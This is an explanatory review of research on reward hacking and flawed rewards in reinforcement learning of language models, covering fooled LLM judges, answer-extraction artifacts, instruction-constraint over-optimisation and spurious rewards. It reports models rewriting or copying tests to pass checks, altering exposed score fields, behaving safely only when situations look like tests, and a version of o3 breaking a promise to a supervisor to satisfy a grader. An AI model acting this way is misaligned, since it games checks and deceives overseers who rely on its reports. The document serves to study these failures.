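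Language models used as judges also have flaws that nobody planted, unlike Egashira and colleagues' triggers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 72-billion-parameter judge compared each response with a reference answer. The responses suddenly became very short. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the responses consisted of one phrase announcing a solution that never followed. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

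Whether a model finds a flaw in its reward can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers trained models against a flawed judge with ten random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed on mathematics problems, mostly into empty responses.

This matters for the OpenAI comparison, which rests on one model of each kind. The baseline may have found exploits that a second run of the same recipe would have missed. In that case, hacking would have lowered its scores, but the trait training might not have been what protected the other model. The baseline's benchmark scores are too high for a collapse and would fit better with a plateau on part of its training tasks.

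### Which models learn to hack

*Countdown-Code* tests whether models will use an exploit that is available to all of them. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its answer and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task, even though cheating would have earned them the same reward.

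The researchers then trained those six models on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of the examples contained cheating, which the filter missed because it checked only whether solutions passed the tests. In the repeated run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses at the peak, and their real success rate collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but hardly cheated.

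When the researchers removed the cheating examples and ran the same reinforcement learning again on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, and cheating stayed near zero even though the exploit was still available. This is good evidence that exploiting the reward can displace real ability on the trained task.

It also shows that a small share of the training data can determine whether a model hacks. OpenAI's 5% of trait conversations could plausibly have reduced hacking similarly, although the comparable mixture that Khursheed and colleagues tried did not.

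### Does the harm spread to unrelated benchmarks?

Most of this evidence is about the task the model trained on. Reduced hacking can explain the GPQA Diamond gain only if OpenAI's baseline also exploited its rewards on science questions, or if exploiting rewards on other tasks had made it worse at science.

Harm could spread this way because a model uses the same parameters for every task, so what it learns from one problem can change its answers to another. Li and colleagues studied this in a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

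When the reward accepted a different wrong answer on each of the 64 problems, the network reached an average accuracy of 97.4%. Each wrong answer earned a reward on one problem but failed on the other 63, so training lowered its probability. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, average accuracy was 84.0%, although the ten runs varied widely and one collapsed. With separate parameters for each problem, the amount of hacking barely depended on how much the accepted wrong answers overlapped.

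By analogy, a trick that works on many tasks, such as editing the tests, should spread more easily than one that depends on a quirk of one test suite. But the network in the experiment learned only one simple task, so the result cannot show that cheating in programming harms scientific reasoning.

In *Countdown-Code*, larger models also cheated more on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, after training on the number puzzles. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had mostly tampered with the files on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. They seem to have learned a general tendency to satisfy the checker by any means. This evidence is still limited to programming, and the figures measure cheating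 rather than how many problems the models could no longer solve.

Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which Llama-3.2-3B, after training with uncorrected verifier errors, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions outside the trained task. This is the closest parallel to GPQA Diamond, because the damage appeared on science questions that offer no tests to manipulate. But the errors were noise in the reward, and the model had not learned to exploit them. The result shows that a faulty reward can damage a small model's performance in another subject. We still don't know whether exploiting a reward does the same, or whether it could explain a modest 4.7-point gap in a much stronger model.

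## Rewards for format, length and explicit instructions

A model can over-optimise its reward without cheating. Most rewards depend on correctness and on details such as where the answer appears or whether a response contains exactly five numbers, and the model learns those details in training too. This can raise or lower a benchmark score without changing the model's reasoning.

### How answer extraction works

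A rule-based checker for mathematics or multiple-choice questions grades only the final answer. An answer extractor first searches the response for that answer, for example inside a box, between tags or after the words "the answer is". The checker then removes differences in notation, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the answer key. If the extractor finds nothing, the response scores zero, however good the reasoning was. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn, by up to 10 points.

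Let *c* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and *f* the share of those correct answers that the extractor finds. If the checker makes no other errors,

score = c × f

A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly but puts half of those answers in the expected place scores 20%. If training raises that share, *f*, from 50% to 90%, the score rises to 36%, although the model still answers 40% of the questions correctly.

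In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a reported gain arises this way. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B often stated its choice in a sentence, while a version trained with RLVR more often put it in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes showed a gain of 30.6 points from the training. Lyu's own extractor, which accepts an answer in either place, showed a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference format gain. A more permissive public extractor showed a gain of only 1.0 point, so even 9.8 may be too high.

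Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of it was format gain. In a separate check, language models read a sample of the responses and estimated the share at 77%. Box-only extractors showed almost no format gain on mathematics problems, where both models already boxed nearly all their answers.

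The 82% applies to small models from one family of training recipes, tested with public extractors that Lyu chose. It does not apply to the gains that developers published. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share was about 2%, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked and the trained model rarely did so unprompted. OpenAI compared two models that had both gone through reinforcement learning, so a large format gain is less likely there than if only one had.

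### Learning the format before the reasoning

Models often learn the expected format early in training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy, which required a correct answer in the trained format, and its lenient accuracy, which ignored the format. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the format from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less.

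The team also identified patterns in the model's internal activity that had grown stronger during training. Most corresponded to arithmetic symbols, line breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. When the team strengthened these patterns in the original model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2% without any reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the format change could produce most of the early gain. Longer training also improved the answers themselves, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% over a further 2,000 steps.

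*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) tested the role of the reward more directly, using a scorer that required both a correct answer and a particular marker before it. A Qwen model gained 62.68 points under this scorer when the reward also required both, and 7.33 points when the reward required only a correct answer.

### When a format reward lowers accuracy

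A reward for format alone can make a model worse at the task. In a small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to put its final answer between tags. Three runs used different rewards:

| Reward | Responses in the right format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
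| 70% correct answer, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The accuracy measure took the last number in the response as the answer, whether or not it was between tags. Under the format-only reward, a wrong answer in tags earned as much as a right one, so training did not reward accuracy. Once all eight responses to a problem had the tags, every advantage was zero and the reward could not bring accuracy back up. This doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell so far in the first place. The combined reward avoided the problem because a correct answer earned more than a wrong one in the same format.

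In another run, the reward required a correct answer inside the tags. Training raised accuracy under that rule from 0.100 to 0.270 but raised last-number accuracy only from 0.265 to 0.282, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to put its answers in the tags.

Each result comes from a single run of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 problems and tested on 50. The collapse under the format-only reward was large and nearly complete within 20 steps, so it is unlikely to be measurement noise. The gains in accuracy are much less certain, and larger models may behave differently.

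A format reward can also raise a score. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B merely for producing a box raised its score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The model could already solve many of the problems, so it had correct answers to put in the box. The reward may also have elicited a style of reasoning that the model had learned earlier, as even random rewards sometimes do.

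### Response length

Some training methods favour certain response lengths even when the designer didn't intend to reward length. Standard GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens (short pieces of text) in a response. If a passing response has an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 in a 100-token response but 0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Similarly, each token of a failing response gets a smaller penalty when the response is longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this pushes the model towards shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

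The effect in GRPO is usually small, because the positive and negative contributions roughly balance. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from an average of 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at about 212. The measurement used only 100 problems, so the difference could be noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the averaging over length.

Length affects a benchmark score mainly when evaluators cap the number of tokens. A model that reaches the cap before stating its answer scores zero, even if its reasoning was correct. Writing long responses can therefore lower a score under a tight cap but have no effect under a generous one. Developers can create the same problem in training. Gupta and Joshi note that penalising cut-off responses adds noise to the reward.

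Model judges often prefer longer responses. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as the judge's accuracy when the better response is longer, minus its accuracy when the better response is shorter. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives reward models a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer to the same mathematics question, to test whether the wrong answer can outscore a correct one because of its length. Training on a reward that favors length would teach a model to write more, which would raise its score on a benchmark with a similar judge but not on one graded against an answer key.

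### Instructions that a program can check

Rewards for following instructions use the same kind of checks as IFEval and IFBench. Developers add constraints to an ordinary request, such as a question about a flower shop's profits, and the reward is the sum or average of the check results. Like the benchmark scores, this reward does not depend on whether the response answers the request.

Pyatkin and colleagues used such rewards to test whether models can learn to follow constraints they haven't practised. They trained a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters on IFEval's types of constraint and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On IFBench constraints about individual words, such as never repeating a word, its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1.

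Every IFBench constraint was new to the model, so it must have learned something general about following constraints. It also learned some details of the training set. For example, models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 scored lower on IFEval than models whose training and test ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as matching the range exactly.

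However, the trained model often followed the constraints but neglected the request. Asked to work out the best price for the flowers while using certain keywords, one model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. When GPT-4.1 rated how well responses answered the request, leaving the constraints aside, it gave higher ratings to the model from before the training. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to general instructions, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only about one and two points.

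*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request came with a constraint to include exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. Judges rated that response 2.00, but the checker gave it full marks because it satisfied the constraint. Among the leading models tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers.

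### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraints

Several teams have tried to correct this by adding a second signal to the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model to rate each response that had earned any reward from the constraint checks. They added 1 to the reward if the rating was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise.

Yoon and colleagues used CALIF, a method that needs no separate judge. It calculates how likely the original model would be to write a response given only the request, without the constraints. It compares that likelihood with those of two reference responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. A response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between the two. It keeps its ordinary reward if its likelihood is below that range and gets zero reward if its likelihood is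 above it.

The upper limit prevents another form of over-optimisation. When the reward simply increased with likelihood, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

*LIFT* takes a third approach and builds content requirements into the training tasks. A language model checks whether each section of a document covers what the prompt asked for, and these checks make up most of the reward.

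All three studies compared their method with training on constraints alone:

| Model and reward | IFBench | Measure that also judges the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, constraints only | 25.5 → 44.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, with a reward model | 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 |
| Average of five small models, constraints only | 27.0 → 44.9 | Quality out of 10: 4.51 → 2.96 |
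| The same five models with CALIF | 27.0 → 34.6 | Quality out of 10: 4.51 → 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, constraints only | 27.0 → 43.0 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on LIFT tasks | 27.0 → 27.8 | AdvancedIF: 39.2 → 40.1 |

AdvancedIF checks responses against criteria written by experts. In every pair, training on constraints alone produced the larger gain on IFBench but the worse result on the broader measure. The LIFT pair is the weakest evidence, because the differences on AdvancedIF are small and the LIFT tasks also differ from the constraint-only data in topic and prompts.

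Some of the fall in quality ratings could be due to the judges' preference for longer responses, because training on constraints alone made responses much shorter. In the *LIFT* experiment, the median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. But length cannot explain the whole fall, because the judge in Yoon and colleagues' study gave its lowest ratings to the long, repetitive responses. An 18-word response to a request for an essay also leaves out most of what the user wanted.

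### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 training run

A model may also try to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may do honest work whenever it believes the grader rewards honest work. A model can also hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader.

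When the grader and the user want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and a model that serves the user behave alike. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict between them. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use style *f*, then

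grader gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Training on the grader's preference alone would not have been enough, because the model might have applied it to users too. The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, did not affect whether the program was correct. The team also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. They converted the rates to log-odds so that gaps near 0% or 100% remained comparable.

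The team applied this method to four saved versions of o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap grew between the early and late versions, whichever authority the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. The team checked whether later versions had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither adequately explained the trend.

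They then tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

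Models trained to hack their rewards also showed larger gaps. For one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Reducing reward hacking might therefore reduce reward-seeking too, but these experiments tested only training that increased reward hacking.

A model that seeks reward could score higher on a benchmark if it guesses correctly what the scorer checks, and lower if it guesses wrong. In one example, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model gave an even number. A scorer checking for an odd number would have marked the answer wrong, even though the model was capable of giving one.

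### Instruction-following scores when over-optimisation falls

A model that fits the details of its reward scores higher on a benchmark whose scorer checks the same details, as long as it doesn't lose too many correct answers. It scores lower when the scorer checks something it has learned to neglect. Training on constraints alone therefore raises IFBench scores but lowers ratings of the answers, and reducing over-optimisation should lower IFBench scores and raise the ratings.

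Yoon and colleagues' experiments with the penalty for moving away from the original model support this prediction. With a weak penalty, training on constraints raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 22.2 to 41.4 but lowered its quality rating from 3.98 to 2.16. A penalty 50 times as strong reduced over-optimisation and kept the rating at 3.98, but the IFBench score reached only 23.0.

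If OpenAI's trait training reduced over-optimisation of constraints, the trait-trained model should have scored lower than the baseline on a benchmark that checks only constraints, such as IFBench, and higher on one that also judges the answer. It scored 1.2 points higher on an unnamed benchmark, which could be noise. If that benchmark checked only constraints, there is no sign of a large reduction in over-optimisation, although better attention to instructions could have offset the expected drop in score.

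The GPQA Diamond gain is easier to check for format effects. If OpenAI kept the two models' responses, it could rescore them with an extractor like Lyu's.

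## When a flawed reward does no harm or raises scores

Many verifier errors only slow training, and some models have improved on benchmarks even when the reward had nothing to do with the right answer. So if OpenAI's baseline trained on flawed rewards, it could still have learned almost as much as from sound ones.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

A verifier's errors are random if they depend only on whether a response is correct, and not on its wording or format. A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one ρ⁺ + J, where ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and J is 1 minus both error rates. If a share p of the group is correct, the group's mean reward is ρ⁺ + Jp on average, and subtracting it leaves

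correct response: (ρ⁺ + J) − (ρ⁺ + Jp) = J(1 − p)

wrong response: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + Jp) = −Jp

A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors shrink both by the same factor, J.

Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, and that the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. J is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A correct response earns 0.8 on average, a wrong one earns 0.1, and the group mean is 0.275. Subtracting the mean gives a correct response +0.525 and a wrong one −0.175, which are 0.7 times the +0.75 and −0.25 they would get under a perfect verifier. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers this factor to roughly 0.68.

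A single update can still reward the wrong response, but over many updates these mistakes mostly cancel because they favour no particular kind of wrong answer. The model therefore moves towards correct answers. Exploitable false positives do not cancel, because the model can learn to trigger them.

Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis in which the speed of learning is proportional to J. At J = 0 the model drifts, and below zero it collapses because wrong responses receive more reward than correct ones. Experiments on code generation broadly agreed, but final scores also depended on the type of error. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. One likely reason is that most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so false positives affect more of the responses.

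### How much noise a model can tolerate

In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers passed and correct ones failed. J was only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. When half of the questions were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

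Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at worst. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, attribute such differences to pretraining. They put wrong answers in the answer key for some of the training questions. This did little harm to Qwen models in mathematics, which features heavily in their pretraining. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen's test scores got worse once at least half of the key was wrong. Llama's mathematics scores got worse at the same point, while its training reward rose about as fast as with a correct key, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong answers.

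The team then gave a small Llama model extra pretraining on mathematics and examples of explicit reasoning. After that, the model improved even with noisy rewards, where it had previously failed. This is good evidence that the difference lies in what a model has already learned, not in a fixed property of the Qwen or Llama family.

The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are distributed. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. GRPO's formula may explain the difference. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, reversing the whole group gives each of them a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on training. Reversing the reward of only one response gives that wrong answer an advantage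 of +2.65.

When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning can also lower the final score. One set-up fixed the number of passes through the data, penalized movement away from the starting model, and left out clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In that set-up, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, and restoring clipping recovered about six points.

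Ordinary verifier errors can do similar harm. When researchers corrected a rule-based checker's false negatives, the final score rose from 51.82 to 54.46. A more accurate reward can therefore raise scores by a few points without any change in reward hacking.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the link between the reward and the right answer altogether. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics questions under five different rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, its score had risen under all five:

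| Reward | A response earns 1 if it | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | matches the answer key | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | matches the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | matches a common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

The random reward is the most surprising case. It is a coin toss, so it accepts half of the wrong responses and rejects half of the correct ones, which makes J zero. The model still made almost three quarters of the gain it made with correct rewards.

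The incorrect-answer reward still carries some useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response had to reach a readable answer to earn the reward. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been right. In a different study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of the labels built from a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct.

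The gains transferred poorly to other model families. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. In most cases, random or incorrect rewards left the scores of Meta's Llama models unchanged or lower. The gains also transferred poorly to new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's pretraining data, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

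Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to improve on MATH-500 after almost any training. Rahman and colleagues trained it on just eight graph puzzles, with correct rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.0 points. The three main explanations researchers have proposed for the gains from random rewards are clipping, contamination and the model's existing strength.

### Clipping that amplifies an existing habit

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving math problems, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. After training on random rewards, the share of responses containing code reached 95.6%.

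Writing code seems to help this model. When the researchers made it begin every response with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. But code cannot be the whole explanation, because the incorrect-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 when the team gave no reward to responses containing Python. The format reward stopped helping under that restriction.

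A random reward doesn't favour code, so something else must. The 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues suggests that clipping does. During an update, GRPO calculates the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocks pushes that would move it further out but allows those that would move it back. Random rewards push the ratio up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel out inside the range, but outside it only the pushes back remain.

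Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its probability can fall below the clipping range's lower limit of 0.68 but cannot exceed the upper limit of 1.02, so any one-sided push it receives is upward. A token with a probability of 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such upward bias. Over many updates, clipping could make a common habit such as writing Python even more common.

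When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. However, their runs without clipping varied widely between random seeds, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the opposite with similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation than this calculation is, because random pushes from the ordinary signal cancel out over many updates while a small bias from clipping adds up.

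### Contamination

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it saw in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data.

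To test whether contamination also explains the gains, the team generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with up to 20 steps and long decimal answers. Exact matches would have been too rare to train on, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards made its training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards that favoured wrong answers made its performance collapse.

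Random rewards therefore failed on problems whose answers the model had not memorized. But long decimal arithmetic also differs a lot from competition mathematics, and the methods Qwen tends to use may help less with it. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison.

Contamination also doesn't explain how a random reward could lead a model to produce memorised answers. Wu and colleagues attribute that step to clipping, so their account depends partly on the mechanism that Chen and colleagues dispute.

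Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. The pattern suggests that Qwen was learning to jump to stored answers, and that this weakened its general grasp of the text.

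The team then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The team could also raise or lower performance on the contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this region. This is better evidence of a cause than the perplexity figures alone.

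The weakness is how the team chose its examples. It treated any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but better formatting or more frequent use of Python could have fixed some of those answers. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where answers to the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to formatting and the model's existing abilities, which may also have contributed to the larger gain on MATH-500.

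### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. With random rewards, the MATH-500 score of a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. That run had no clipping and later broke down, but the model also improved with clipping. The Qwen model QwQ-32B improved on past AIME problems, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on them. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show comparable gains on MATH-500.

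They support the idea with a formula. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, a random reward destroys on average

n(G − n) / G

of the signal in favour of correct responses. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so the damage seems to shrink as a model gets stronger. But n(G − n)/G is also the entire signal that a perfect verifier would have given. A random reward wipes out all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why strong models have steadier scores, but it does not explain why the scores rise.

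The experiments do not rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of prior exposure to MATH-500. They argue that contamination alone should also have helped the small Qwen model, but Shao and colleagues found that random rewards did improve this model, though more slowly.

### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, made the untrained Qwen models much less accurate. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original work, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and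 Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting alone before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

Contamination and a low starting score together best explain why the gain is so large on MATH-500, why it shrinks on newer questions and why other model families mostly do not improve. How a random reward starts the change is still unclear. The experiments on clipping contradict each other, and Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. Shao and colleagues state in their revised abstract that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

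OpenAI's two models are less likely to differ for these reasons. They had the same starting point, and both received a large amount of reinforcement learning on standard tasks. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, models that had already been through reinforcement learning improved very little under nearly all the rewards. If the baseline had already learned to use its existing abilities, the trait training would have less to bring out.

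### Training that rewarded hacking

The random-reward experiments used uninformative rewards, not rewards that a model actively exploits. Khursheed and colleagues studied exploitation more directly. They trained gpt-oss-20b and their constitution-trained models on exploitable programming tasks, then tested them on the original LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks, which have honest solutions.

After this training, the models solved more of the original LiveCodeBench tasks than before but fewer of the original SWE-bench tasks. Accuracy on GPQA also fell, as one would expect if learning to hack in programming harmed scientific reasoning, but only slightly.

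These changes are uncertain. The appendix plots the solve rates as averages over repeated runs, but its text does not give the size of either main change. Each model attempted each task once. In a single run, the margin of error is about nine points for the roughly 100 LiveCodeBench tasks at a solve rate near 70%, and about five points for the roughly 350 SWE-bench tasks at a solve rate near 50%. Repeating the training three times reduces this noise but does not add tasks.

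Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the split. LiveCodeBench problems are short and self-contained, and the training included olympiad programming problems, so some of the practice was relevant. Even in an exploitable environment, a model earns rewards for real solutions and gets used to running code and reading test results. SWE-bench requires careful changes to a large codebase, and a model in the habit of quickly satisfying the visible test may miss the real fault.

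The LiveCodeBench gain may also include false passes, because a program written to fit the visible tests can pass on an original task as well as on an impossible one. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's hack rate much more on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks than on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, so false passes would have raised the LiveCodeBench score more than the SWE-bench score. Scoring the same programs on hidden tests would show how much of the gain was real.

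The runs that mixed in rewards for following the constitution are the most relevant comparison for OpenAI's result. In these runs, one constitution-trained model's solve rate rose from 66% to 82% on LiveCodeBench, and the other's rose from 49% to 57% on SWE-bench. Mixing in ordinary chat produced no such rise. Alignment training thus coincided with better coding scores even though it did not reduce hacking, which fits the idea that good habits can raise scores directly. But each model improved clearly on only one of the two benchmarks, so chance remains a serious possibility.

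Khursheed and colleagues also trained the two constitution-trained models on bug-fixing tasks whose tests the models could not alter. This kept hacking on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks to 0.5% and 6.4%, compared with 52% and 13% after training on exploitable tasks. They do not report solve rates for this control, so the exploitable tasks may have taught the models something useful, and sound rewards may have taught them more.

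### Shortcuts that leave ordinary performance intact

An exploit hinders learning when a model uses it instead of solving the task. Some exploits can be added to a genuine solution, so using them gives the model no incentive to stop solving the task.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested four environments with loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that scored well on an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score field. In some cases, models used the shortcut more often while their usual performance score held steady or improved.

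GRPO can cancel out the effect of an exploit that every response uses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and changing an exposed score field earns 1 more. If all eight responses to a problem change the field and two are also correct, the correct responses get a reward of 2 and the rest get 1. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the extra point, so the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73, the same as without the exploit. If the score were capped at 1, every response would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

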